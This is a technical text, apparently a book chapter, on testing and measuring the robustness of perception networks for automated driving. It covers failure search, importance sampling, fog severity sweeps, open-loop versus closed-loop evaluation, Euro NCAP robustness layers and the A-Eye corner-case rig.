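Nine rounds of 20 cases take 45 minutes. The method works here because the network's confidence falls gradually as conditions worsen. If a weakness has no such gradual decline around it, such as a single printed pattern that the network mistakes for a road sign, the method is no better than random draws at finding it.

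The score used to guide a search determines what kind of failure it finds. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) describes an earlier search for automatic braking failures that scored the pedestrian's distance from the car's field of view, the car's speed at the closest point, and the certainty of the detection. It included detection certainty because a crash with an undetected pedestrian is a failure of the detector rather than the braking system. A search for perception failures would look for those undetected pedestrians instead.

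An unrestricted search for failures soon produces cases such as a pedestrian 60 metres away in fog with 20 metres of visibility, whom nobody could see. Engineers therefore need a rule for which failures count. In fog, they could count only failures where at least 10 percent of the pedestrian's contrast remains, which requires visibility of at least 1.3 times the distance to the pedestrian.

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) used a comparable rule in a search for highway crashes. A program controlled a second car and tried to make the tested car hit it. The program earned a reward only if it had left the tested car enough room to react, and received a penalty if it had cut in too close. In 4,000 runs each, a genetic algorithm found clearly more valid failures than choosing actions at random did. The tests used a simple two-dimensional simulator and concerned driving decisions,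 so they support the general approach but don't show how well it works for cameras.

Guided search is the fastest way to find failures, but its raw failure count gives no information about their frequency. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, give a clear example. They tested how an open-source driving system, Autoware Mini, brakes for a crossing pedestrian, and counted a failure whenever the moving car came too close. They used the same genetic algorithm throughout but evaluated its cases in different ways:

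| How the search evaluated its cases | Share of tests that failed | Failures per three-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed simulator for every case | 20 percent | 76 |
| A learned model predicted the score, with the detailed simulator for uncertain cases | 55 percent | 164 |
| Simple simulator where both simulators should agree, detailed simulator elsewhere | 60 percent | 247 |

The driving system was the same in every row. Even when every case ran in the detailed simulator, the share varied from 10 to 39 percent across six repeated runs.

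The third approach could save time on a rig too, if engineers ran routine cases in software and kept the rig for doubtful ones. But the simple simulator gives the driving system the true positions of all objects, so it can't reveal a perception failure. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of pedestrian cases that had passed in the simple simulator, 20 percent failed in the detailed one.

### A thousand misses from one weakness

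Once a search finds a weak spot, it keeps producing cases nearby, because those score best. The search with the learned model found more than twice as many failures as the one that used the detailed simulator throughout. But when Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures, the search with the learned model had covered only 11 percent of the groups, against 60 percent for the other. Comparing the searches by number of failures would therefore favor the one that found fewer kinds. The percentages are based on groups that at least one of the methods found, so a search that covered every group could still have missed other kinds of failure.

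To group crashes, Humeniuk and colleagues first remove near-duplicates by comparing the two cars' relative positions and speeds over the last eight time steps before each crash. They then turn each remaining crash into a sequence of events, such as "cuts in ahead, brakes, collision", and measure how different two crashes are by counting the events they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. A program links each crash to the ones most similar to it and looks for densely linked clusters. This grouped about 200 different failures per system into about 12 failure modes.

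The number 12 depends partly on human judgement, because the researchers tuned the method to match about 100 scenarios they had sorted by hand. Counting clusters instead of failures still changes the comparison between search methods. In the second stage of *Dynasto*, which varied the cars' starting positions and speeds, a genetic algorithm found 31 percent more failures than random search on one of the two systems, but only slightly more clusters, and the difference in clusters could have been due to chance.

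A useful record of each miss includes the factor levels and the network's output. Suppose an overnight search produces 1,000 misses. In 920, the network detects nothing where a person in a yellow jacket stands in fog beyond 40 metres. In the other 80, it labels a nearby person in a reflective vest as a road sign. The search has found two kinds of failure, and the one with fewer misses may be more urgent because it can occur without fog.

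Engineers can check whether a group of failures has a single cause by changing one factor in some of its cases. If they replace the yellow jacket with a grey coat in 50 of the 920 cases and the network then detects nearly everyone, the jacket is part of the cause throughout the group. If it detects only half of them, the group probably mixes two weaknesses. The many variants are also useful because they show at what distance and visibility the misses begin.

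### From test failures to a road rate

Importance sampling lets engineers concentrate on difficult cases and still estimate a real-world failure rate. They draw cases from a test distribution that contains far more fog than real traffic does, and give each case a weight to correct for this:

weight = probability of the case in real driving / probability of the case in the test.

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed cases, divided by the number of cases run. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016) used this ratio to calculate a crash rate from simulations in which the car in front moved more violently than cars with real drivers do.

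Suppose traffic observations show that 99 percent of encounters with pedestrians happen in clear air, and that one in 10,000 involves a yellow jacket at 45 metres in thick fog. The engineers run 10,000 cases and give half of them to that one combination:

| Situation | Real share | Test share | Weight | Cases | Misses | Misses × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick fog, yellow jacket, 45 metres | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 0.40 |
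| All other fog | 0.0099 | 0.3 | 0.033 | 3,000 | 30 | 0.99 |
| Clear air | 0.99 | 0.2 | 4.95 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

The network missed 2,030 of the 10,000 pedestrians, or 20 percent. The weighted misses add up to 1.39, so the real-world miss rate is 1.39 / 10,000 = 0.000139, or one miss in about 7,200 encounters. Multiplying each situation's real-world share by its miss rate and adding the results gives the same figure: 0.0001 × 0.4 + 0.0099 × 0.01 = 0.000139. The unweighted rate of 20 percent was therefore too high by a factor of about 1,500.

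The rig runs these cases in under two days, which is enough to estimate the rate of misses in fog to within about 25 percent. Drawing cases at random in their real-world proportions would take about 425,000 cases, or 74 days, to reach the same precision. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar reduction for a traffic-sign classifier. Its method reached a relative error of 10 percent with 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

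The clear-air row shows no misses in 2,000 cases, but the true miss rate could still be as high as 0.15 percent. Because nearly all encounters happen in clear air, a rate that high would make the overall rate more than ten times the estimate. A single miss in those cases would have raised the estimate from one in 7,200 to about one in 1,600. The engineers would need about 21,000 clear-air cases without a miss, or nearly four days of testing, to show that clear air adds no more to the overall rate than fog does.

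If the test included no clear-air cases, no weight could correct for the gap, and the estimate would be too low without any sign of a problem. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, therefore recommends always drawing part of the sample from ordinary conditions. It also describes how to combine guided search with importance sampling. Engineers first search for the region where failures occur, then draw new cases from it with known probabilities and apply the weights. They can't simply reweight the cases from the search itself, because the program chose those based on earlier results, not with fixed probabilities.

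*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) adds an upper limit on the failure probability that is valid for a finite number of tests. In an example with adaptive cruise control, the limit tightened faster than with plain sampling. The limit still depends on the rig resembling the road and on having the right shares for how often conditions occur in real traffic. Engineers have to count the shares for combinations of conditions, because multiplying separate figures for fog and clothing gives the wrong share if people dress differently in fog. This becomes difficult with many factors, and *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (2019) calls the choice of a good test distribution for complex scenarios an open problem.

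### Screening cases for the test track

Testers can also use a rig to select cases for a more realistic, more expensive test. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) suggests reusing the critical cases from simulation on hardware rigs and tracks. In *Prescan Extension Testing of an ADAS Camera* (2023), Bartholomew, Guenther and colleagues screened cases on a camera-in-the-loop rig with a Mobileye 6, the driver-assistance camera the Kraków team also used.

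One team began on a test track, with a stationary dummy vehicle and dummy pedestrian. A camera doesn't react at exactly the same moment in every run, so they used the track results to calculate corridors that contain its normal variation. They then placed the camera in front of a screen showing scenes from Siemens Prescan, a driving simulator. They varied the type of vehicle and pedestrian, the amount of precipitation and the atmospheric conditions, and compared the camera's reactions with the corridors. In some scenarios the camera reacted late or not at all, and the team proposed those for further testing on the track.

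A first report counts as late if the pedestrian is closer than the near edge of the corridor. If the camera normally first reports a pedestrian dummy between 38 and 46 metres away, a first report at 36 metres in fog should be checked, but one at 39 metres is within the normal range. If 2.5 percent of normal runs fall on the late side of the corridor, a rig that runs 5,760 cases a day will flag about 144 of them by chance. Repeating each flagged case a few times removes most of these false flags with little extra testing.

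A corridor from the track also can't separate the effect of fog from the effect of the screen. If the camera reacts late to everything on the monitor, its reactions will fall outside the corridor even in clear-air scenes. So engineers should first show the original track scenes on the screen and check that the reactions stay inside the corridor. They still can't know whether a flagged failure is real until someone repeats it with real objects.

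### Scenes unlike the training data

All these methods choose among factors that somebody has already listed, and a network may have seen similar scenes in training. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures how much this matters. It notes that researchers who use the CARLA driving simulator usually test their models on the same kinds of scenario they trained them on. Geiger, quoted in Futurism, says that what looks like strong benchmark performance "may just be strong memorization".

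*Fail2Drive* contains 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair has a standard CARLA scenario, and the other has the same road and traffic but one unfamiliar change. The difference between a driving system's results on the two routes therefore measures the effect of that change. The changes fall into 17 classes, including animals crossing the road instead of pedestrians, cars parked at odd angles, construction sites without their usual signs, and a wall printed with a picture of the road ahead.

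The researchers ran seven recent driving models, and the success rate fell by 22.8 percent on average. *BLUE* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, gives the calculation:

relative change = 100 × (unfamiliar − familiar) / familiar.

On the new routes, the success rate of the model SimLingo fell from 79.3 to 55.0 percent, a relative fall of 30.6 percent. A rule-based program with access to the simulator's own data completed 95.3 percent of the new routes, so they were feasible.

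Several results show what the models had memorised. TransFuser++ sometimes steered round a standard construction site, but never when the main warning sign was missing. In other scenes, its lidar clearly recorded an obstacle in the lane, but the model drew no bounding box there. HiP-AD was more likely to detect an animal as a pedestrian if the animal had visible, humanlike legs. Animals with compact bodies, such as pigs and crocodiles, were often missed or misclassified.

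Not all of the fall is due to perception. The model PlanT 2.0 gets the true position of every object from the simulator, so it can't fail at perception, yet its success rate fell more than any other model's, from 85.0 to 58.0 percent. Among the four strongest models, the combined score for driving quality and success fell by about 7 percent when only the appearance of something ahead changed, but by 54 percent in scenes that called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that the results carry over to real cars, and a benchmark of deliberately strange scenes can't show how often such scenes occur.

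A network can also memorise a laboratory's own test cases. If engineers retrain it on the yellow-jacket misses and run the same cases again, a better score may only mean that the network has learned those images. *Fail2Drive* forbids training on its scenarios for this reason. A rig team can similarly set aside some of its pedestrian models, jackets and backgrounds before the first search and use them only to check repairs.

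## Measuring robustness

Robustness is how well performance holds up as conditions worsen. Engineers measure it by making conditions worse in controlled steps. A search for failures can show that a network misses people in thick fog, but not how thick the fog can get before the network detects them too late. Engineers need that limit to decide when a car may drive.

### Thickening the fog step by step

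In a severity sweep, engineers keep the scenes fixed and increase a single disturbance step by step. For example, on a rig that simulates a car approaching a pedestrian at 50 km/h, they might prepare 300 approaches with different people, clothing and backgrounds. They would run all 300 in clear air, then rerun them in thicker and thicker fog. If control runs show that the rig is stable, any change in the results comes from the fog.

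At each step, testers record the first-detection distance, which is how far away the pedestrian is when the network starts detecting them continuously. Testers also record the detection rate, which is the share of approaches in which continuous detection starts early enough for the car to stop.

A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second. If it takes half a second to react, it covers 6.9 metres before braking. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes another 13.9² / (2 × 6) = 16.1 metres, so the car needs 23 metres in total. Suppose the requirement is that the network detects at least 99 percent of pedestrians by that distance. Plotted against visibility, the results might follow these invented figures:

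| Visibility | Average first detection | Loss relative to clear air | Detected by 23 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 60 metres | – | 300 of 300 |
| 100 metres | 54 metres | 10 percent | 300 |
| 70 metres | 45 metres | 25 percent | 300 |
| 50 metres | 36 metres | 40 percent | 300 |
| 40 metres | 30 metres | 50 percent | 291 |
| 30 metres | 24 metres | 60 percent | 189 |

The system first fails to meet the requirement between 50 and 40 metres of visibility. Engineers can narrow this range with another 300 approaches at 45 metres, which take 75 minutes at four cases a minute. If they had used the average first-detection distance, they would have placed the limit in much thicker fog. At 30 metres of visibility, that average is still above 23 metres, but the network detects more than a third of the pedestrians too late.

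The third column gives the relative performance loss:

loss = 100 × (result in clear air − result with the disturbance) / result in clear air.

The percentage loss in detection distance is useful for comparing disturbances or software versions, but it doesn't show whether a system is safe. A system whose detection distance falls by 50 percent, from 80 to 40 metres, can still stop in time, while one whose distance falls by only 27 percent, from 30 to 22 metres, can't.

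The limit also depends on the car's braking and speed. Fog often comes with a wet road, and in the earlier wet-road example, weaker braking of 5 m/s² raised the stopping distance to 26 metres. That would move the limit to thinner fog. A slower car can stop in time in thicker fog. If the network detects 99 percent of pedestrians by the time the car is 17 metres away when visibility is 30 metres, a car at 41 km/h can still stop in time under the original assumptions. A carmaker could therefore use the sweep to set a maximum speed for each level of visibility.

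### What 300 clean runs establish

At 50 metres of visibility, the network detected all 300 pedestrians in time. As in the yellow-jacket grid, 300 runs without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below about 1 percent. In general, *n* runs without a failure show with the same confidence that it is below about 3 / *n*, so showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 such runs.

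If one run fails, engineers need 473 runs in total, rather than 300, to show a failure probability below 1 percent. They also can't repeat the test until a set has no failures. If a maker tests ten software releases that each fail in 1 percent of runs, each release has a 5 percent chance of passing 300 runs without a failure, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

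The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 300 images in ten seconds, but if they all show one pedestrian in one approach, they count as a single run. Replaying identical frames through direct data injection adds no information if the network has no random elements, because the output is the same every time. On a camera-in-the-loop rig, sensor noise makes the repeats differ slightly, so they show how repeatable the measurement is, but not how the network handles other pedestrians.

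Repetition across runs reduces the number of independent results and is easier to overlook. Suppose the 300 approaches use only 15 pedestrian models, 20 times each, and the network either always or never detects a given model. The 300 runs then give only 15 independent results. If the network detects all 15 models, the upper limit on the failure probability is still 18 percent at 95 percent confidence, because 0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05. In most real cases, the number of independent results lies between 15 and 300. Even a valid limit applies only to the kinds of people, clothing and scenes that engineers sampled for the runs.

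### Detections that don't last

The sweep counted a first detection only if the network kept detecting the pedestrian, because confidence can collapse again as the car gets closer. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues observed this both in simulation and on the road (*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, 2026).

Researchers at NIST, the American standards institute, simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h) in CARLA. They ran a group of five detection networks, called an ensemble, on the same images and calculated the mean and spread of their confidence scores. The scene passed if the mean confidence reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the car's stopping distance on a dry road, and did not fall below that level afterwards.

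The first experiment varied cloud, rain, fog and two angles of the sun across three levels each. Combined with four degrees of sign obstruction, this made 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second experiment, with 1,056 scenarios, used harsher weather and more ways of hiding or altering the sign. Fog and a low sun delayed detection most among the weather factors, and obstruction delayed it further.

In one clear-weather scenario, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. The mean confidence was still close to zero at the stopping distance and reached 0.75 only about 13.5 metres from the sign. With the same ambulance at night in the rain, the mean confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 three metres later and then recovered. Braking software that acted on this signal might start braking and then release the brakes.

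Vassilev and colleagues also drove a real car towards a stop sign that a person was partly blocking. At 10 mph, the mean detection confidence rose above 0.75 about 28 metres from the sign, dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered at 7 metres. At 25 mph, it was zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres and rose above 0.75 only at about 13 metres. Two drives are too few to confirm the simulated failure rates, but late and unstable detection both occurred with real images.

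The spread is attractive as a warning signal because engineers can calculate it without ground truth, and when the networks disagree, at least some of them must be wrong. But in the 25 mph drive, all five networks wrongly agreed that there was no sign, so the spread was narrow. Engineers therefore need separate evidence that the networks are right before they can rely on a narrow spread.

The pass mark can be too strict, and in rain it can be too lenient. If four networks give the sign a confidence of 0.9 and the fifth misses it, the mean is 0.72 and the scene fails, although a car with any of the first four would have detected the sign. The researchers used the dry-road stopping distance for every scenario, but by their formula the distance at 30 mph roughly doubles to 50.7 metres on wet asphalt. A scenario that passed in heavy rain may therefore still have been unsafe.

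Testing every combination also limited the first experiment to three levels of each weather factor. Three levels are enough to find out which factors matter, but locating a limit requires a sweep with finer steps. CARLA's simplified weather adds uncertainty that only comparison with real fog and rain can resolve.

### The same disturbance in an image and on a drive

Sweeps can cover many disturbances besides weather. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) collected 38 kinds of image disturbance from earlier research and kept 32. They dropped those that made the image invalid as a driving scene, such as turning the road upside down, and one that took too long to compute between frames. The rest included noise, blur, weather effects, altered colours and black patches.

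The researchers gave each disturbance five levels of severity. To set the highest, they increased the disturbance until they could no longer understand the scene, then went back one step. This excludes failures on images that no human driver could use. However, the third level of blur isn't necessarily as severe as the third level of snow, and neither corresponds to a measurable weather condition. Testing at a series of visibility distances in metres is harder to set up, but engineers can compare the results with weather records.

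The researchers measured the effects at two levels. At the component level, the network SegFormer assigned each pixel of a synthetic street image to a class, such as road or car. They scored the overlap with the ground truth by IoU, this time for regions of pixels instead of boxes. At the system level, another network, DAVE-2, steered and accelerated a simulated car on ten roads. With five levels of severity, that made 50 drives per disturbance in each of two simulators. The results, averaged over the five levels, include these:

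| Disturbance | IoU | Drives completed, Udacity simulator | Drives completed, Donkey Car simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Random bright and dark pixels | 0.41 | 96 percent | 100 percent |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24 percent | 82 percent |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54 percent | 90 percent |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30 percent | 96 percent |
| Changed contrast | 0.66 | 90 percent | 52 percent |

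An engineer who had only the IoU column would start by making the system more robust to random pixels, which hardly affected the driving, and might ignore snow, which ended 70 percent of the drives in one simulator. But SegFormer and DAVE-2 are different networks with different tasks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of moving from images to driving. It does show that engineers can't assume the worst disturbance for one network is also the worst for another. Results also differed between the two simulators, probably because they model the car's movement differently, according to Lambertenghi and colleagues.

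The team also trained the networks on the disturbances and then tested them in simulated weather. DAVE-2's success rate rose from 14 to 57 percent in fog and from 42 to 78 percent in rain. But the car's position in the lane became less steady in most conditions, a side effect that engineers would have missed if they had measured only completed drives.

### Why good scores can accompany bad driving

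Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) made a cleaner comparison in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* by putting the same two networks through both kinds of test. Both networks turn camera images directly into steering commands. In the paper's title, "offline" means open-loop and "online" means closed-loop. A network failed the open-loop test if its average steering error reached 2.5 degrees, and failed the closed-loop test if the simulated car strayed about a metre from the centre of its lane. In 50 random scenarios, the two tests disagreed 44 percent of the time for one network and 34 percent for the other. In every disagreement, the network had passed the open-loop test and failed the closed-loop one.

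A larger follow-up, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), added a third network and used 90 scenarios. Open-loop and closed-loop tests disagreed in 46, 63 and 60 percent of the scenarios for the three networks. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network again passed the open-loop test but failed in closed loop. The team then looked for rules to predict when the two tests would agree, so that engineers could skip some of the resource-intensive closed-loop tests, but no rule was right more than 71 percent of the time.

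Small steering errors add up. In one scenario, the steering error never reached 1 degree in any image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. A car heading 1 degree off course is 1.5 metres off after 86 metres if nothing corrects it. In an open-loop test, the next image shows the car back where the reference driver put it, so the error never builds up.

Open-loop images rarely show the views a car would have after drifting off course. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey, lists this among the structural reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. Another is that open-loop scores often penalise valid alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the other side. Researchers can partly compensate for the missing views with extra cameras. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), errors on images from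 side-mounted cameras predicted driving quality better than errors on forward images alone.

In a replication, *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) challenged the conclusion that open-loop tests can't reveal these failures. They objected that averaging the error over a whole drive dilutes a few bad seconds with a long stretch of good driving, and that the correct steering angles came from an autopilot that had followed a different path. They instead scored only the three seconds before each failure and took the correct angle from the most similar labelled image.

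With these changes, open-loop and closed-loop results in simulation agreed in 94 percent of scenarios for one network and 100 percent for the other. On a small radio-controlled car, they agreed in 83 and 86 percent. When Stocco and colleagues averaged over whole simulated drives, as the original study had, the open-loop score missed 11 of 18 failures for one network and 9 of 18 for the other.

The replication shows convincingly that the errors existed and that averaging had hidden them. It is weaker evidence that engineers could have found the failures without a closed loop. The researchers knew when each car had left the road, so they knew which three seconds to score. Their images also came from the failing drives, so they included views from a drifting car. A tester with only a recording of a good driver has neither advantage, although scoring the worst three seconds of each recording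 would at least avoid diluting brief errors in an average.

Those experiments concern steering. To study perception that outputs a list of objects, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 detectors, one at a time, into a complete driving system in CARLA. The widely used average precision predicted driving performance worse than the nuScenes Detection Score, which also counts errors in an object's position, size, direction and speed. This is consistent with the earlier example in which a box with an IoU of 0.9 misplaced a pedestrian by 5 metres.

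Studies of planned routes show a similar pattern. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight driving methods on two benchmarks. The plain distance between the planned and recorded paths had no statistically significant relation to closed-loop performance. A composite score that included safety and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance, where 1 means identical rankings. The collision part of that score reached only 0.45, because the methods scored too close to the maximum to tell apart. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the same model ranked last of five in both open-loop and closed-loop tests, but different models ranked first.

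Open-loop scores are therefore useful for eliminating poor versions of the network and for running long sweeps with little compute. Engineers can then use closed-loop runs to test near the limits those sweeps suggest, or to measure how long a drive lasts before the network's errors end it.

### Robustness layers in Euro NCAP's ratings

Robustness has also entered consumer safety ratings. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, added what it calls robustness layers to its crash-avoidance protocol for 2026. The protocol starts from standard scenarios under closely controlled conditions. The manufacturer predicts how its car will perform at each combination of speed and impact position, and testers check a random selection. The layers then add variations to these scenarios, as Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, describe:

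| Group | What varies | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Type and appearance of the other road user; rain, fog, dirt, ice and humidity; darkness, glare and surrounding clutter | Often data from public roads |
| Decision and control | The driver's actions before the crash; the target's speed, acceleration, starting position and direction | Generally tests on a proving ground |

Perez and colleagues, one of whom works for Euro NCAP, measured how the layers that a proving ground can reproduce affect a production-grade camera and a long-range radar. They mounted both sensors on a car, used robots to drive it and compared the detections with positions from satellite navigation accurate to 2 centimetres. For each distance range, they calculated the share of outputs in which the sensor detected the target.

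Poor light had by far the largest effect. The camera detected the target less often and misjudged its distance and speed more. The radar, which emits its own signal, was hardly affected. This supports combining the two sensors at night, but the result comes from one camera and one radar, and other models may differ.

Changing the target's direction also made the camera detect targets 100 to 150 metres away less often and make larger distance errors with closer ones. Euro NCAP classes this change as a decision and control layer, but a car that fails such a test may have a perception problem. A rig that records the camera's output separately could show whether perception or decision and control is responsible.

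The researchers left out the appearance layer because proving grounds use artificial targets. If the camera fails to recognise a dummy in an unusual colour, such as one wearing a yellow jacket, it may be because the altered dummy no longer resembles a real person. Laboratory images of real people and road recordings avoid this problem.

Unlike a sweep, a layer also tests only one level of severity. For example, the protocol specifies darkness of 1 lux. Passing at 1 lux shows that the car works at that level, but not how close it came to failing.

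### What a single average hides

Combining the results of a sweep over many disturbances into one robustness score can hide a dangerous condition. In the yellow-jacket grid, for example, a network could have a 93 percent detection rate overall and still miss everyone in a yellow jacket in heavy rain.

Averaging results over several disturbance levels can hide large losses at the worst level. In the disturbance study by Lambertenghi and colleagues, SegFormer's IoU fell from 0.66 to 0.56 (15 percent) when averaged over five levels of fog, but to 0.29 (56 percent) at the worst level. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and published the full logs.

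Averages are still useful to a developer who has to rank hundreds of software versions, because an average over many runs varies less by chance than the result for any one condition. If engineers weight each condition by its share of real traffic, the average also estimates the overall failure rate. But a rare condition then gets a tiny weight, however badly the network performs in it.

Reporting only the worst condition can also mislead, because chance alone can make one condition look worse than the rest. Suppose a network misses 1 percent of pedestrians in each of 20 conditions, and engineers run 300 cases of each. The expected number of misses is three per condition, but the worst condition will usually show six or more, making it look at least twice as bad as a typical condition even though all 20 are equally hard. Engineers should therefore retest the worst condition with new scenes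 before they try to fix the network.

For a safety decision, they can keep a separate requirement for each condition, as in that grid, and use the average only to rank the versions that meet every requirement. This protects only against failures in conditions that somebody chose to measure separately. If the tests treated fog as a single condition and the network failed only on people in yellow jackets in fog, good results with other clothing could again hide the weakness.

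## A worked example: people driving by the network's output

Having people drive guided by the network's output, and recording where they get into danger, can reveal weaknesses that nobody chose to measure. *A-Eye* (Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk, 2022) describes a rig for doing this at the University of Wuppertal. The paper reports few enough failures that a reader can recalculate the results by hand and see how much can be concluded from such numbers.

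### Two drivers in one simulated car

The rig has two driving seats, each with a steering wheel, pedals and a monitor, and both control the same car in the CARLA simulator. The semantic driver sees only the network's labelled image, in which each pixel's colour stands for a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The safety driver sees the ordinary simulated scene and intervenes when necessary. If the network misses a pedestrian, the semantic driver has no reason to brake, so the safety driver has to brake or steer. The safety driver's controls take priority, and using them ends the drive and saves its last three seconds as a corner case.

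The two drivers then record the reason for the intervention: an overlooked pedestrian, an overlooked vehicle, a broken traffic rule or boredom. The labelled image doesn't show whether a traffic light is red, so the display adds this information from the simulator. The rig therefore can't reveal whether the network confuses red with green.

The labelled image also has to appear fast enough to drive by. Kowol (2023), in *Improving Neural Networks for Automated Driving using Corner Cases and Sensorfusion*, reports that the first network processed only about one image per second. A smaller network called Fast-SCNN, smaller images and faster code cut the processing time to 33 milliseconds per image, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 46 centimetres. Spreading the view over three monitors would have reduced the rate from 30 images per second to 11, so each driver had only one monitor.

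### Stopping the training early

Kowol and colleagues normally trained their networks for 200 epochs, or passes through all the training images, but stopped after five for the network that was to produce the corner cases. This network recognised the road and nearby road users but recognised distant objects poorly. With it, the safety driver intervened every 3.34 kilometres on average. At that rate, collecting 50 corner cases takes about 167 kilometres of driving, and a better network would have required more.

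This shortcut is risky because a fully trained network may handle scenes that a weak one cannot. In a preprint of the paper, Kowol and colleagues warn that testers must check whether data from such harsher conditions are relevant to actual use. They therefore evaluated the corner cases with fully trained networks.

The researchers selected 50 corner cases involving pedestrians. Each provided 30 frames (three seconds at 10 images per second), for a total of 1,500. These replaced 1,500 of the 5,100 frames in the original training set. The new frames contained more pedestrians, which could improve pedestrian recognition whether or not the scenes were critical. To check this, the researchers made another training set with about as many pedestrian pixels but no corner cases.

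They trained a network on each set and tested all three on 21 new corner cases and 21 ordinary scenes:

| Training set | Pedestrian pixels per scene | Pedestrian IoU, critical scenes | Average IoU of all classes, critical scenes | Pedestrian IoU, ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,584 | 0.460 | 0.695 | 0.494 |
| Extra pedestrians | 6,101 | 0.540 | 0.691 | 0.559 |
| Corner cases | 6,216 | 0.568 | 0.717 | 0.538 |

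The paper's text does not match these figures. Kowol and colleagues write that extra pedestrians had no positive effect on the pedestrian score and that corner cases raised it by 2.19 percent. In their table, extra pedestrians raised the score by 0.080 and corner cases by 0.108. The 2.19 matches the rise in the average over all classes, from 0.6954 to 0.7173, so the text probably describes the wrong column.

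The table shows, however, that adding ordinary pedestrians to the training data, which needs no rig or drivers, produced about three-quarters of the improvement in critical scenes. The corner cases added another 0.028. Each score is an average over five training runs, but the paper doesn't give the spread between runs, so this difference could be due to chance. In ordinary scenes, the network trained with extra pedestrians did better.

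### What 45 interventions can show

In a second campaign, the same two people drove with the three fully trained networks, without knowing which training set was used for each network. The maps and weather were the same as before.

| Training set | Distance | Corner cases | Corner cases per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 121 km | 13 | 10.7 |
| Extra pedestrians | 163 km | 21 | 12.9 |
| Corner cases | 153 km | 11 | 7.2 |

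The network trained on corner cases had a rate 33 percent below the original network's, and Kowol and colleagues conclude that such training makes new corner cases less frequent. But small counts vary a lot by chance. To compare two rates based on *x*₁ and *x*₂ failures, testers can calculate

*s* = √(1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂).

Dividing and multiplying the ratio of the rates by e^(1.96*s*) gives the lower and upper ends of an approximate 95 percent interval. For 11 and 13 failures, *s* is 0.41 and e^(1.96*s*) is 2.23. The ratio is 7.2 / 10.7 = 0.67, so the interval runs from 0.67 / 2.23 = 0.30 to 0.67 × 2.23 = 1.49.

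| Comparison | Ratio of rates | Approximate 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Corner cases against original | 0.67 | 0.30 to 1.49 |
| Corner cases against extra pedestrians | 0.56 | 0.27 to 1.16 |
| Extra pedestrians against original | 1.20 | 0.60 to 2.40 |

A ratio of 1 means no difference, and all three intervals include it. The corner cases may have cut the rate by 70 percent or raised it by nearly half. If the true ratio is 0.67, the drivers would need to cover about eight times the distance to have an 80 percent chance of showing an improvement over the original network.

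Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the formula assumes that failures occur independently at a constant rate. If they did, the standard deviation of the distances between failures would be about equal to the average. For the original network, the paper reports an average of 7.73 kilometres and a standard deviation of 14.25 kilometres, which suggests that the failures came in clusters.

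### 3.34 kilometres against 67,600

Kowol and colleagues compare the 3.34 kilometres between interventions with about 67,600 kilometres per accident for automated cars on the road. The second number is about 20,000 times the first, but the networks, events and settings all differ, so the ratio doesn't measure how much faster the rig finds failures.

Stopping training early explains only a small part of the gap. With the fully trained network and the original data, the drivers still had a corner case every 9.3 kilometres, less than three times the distance with the five-epoch network. Some of that gain may come from the drivers' extra practice. Fast-SCNN is a small network, and 5,100 simulated frames is far less training data than the makers of real automated cars use.

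The road figure comes from *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017), which counted 26 accidents in about 1.09 million miles. The automated car was not at fault in 22 of them, and most were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit it. An intervention on the rig is more like a disengagement, in which a test driver takes over or the system hands back control. The paper reports 5,326 disengagements over roughly the same period. Over the same mileage, that is one every 330 kilometres, which reduces the factor from 20,000 to about 100. This figure is rough because the mileage leaves out companies that had disengagements but no accidents.

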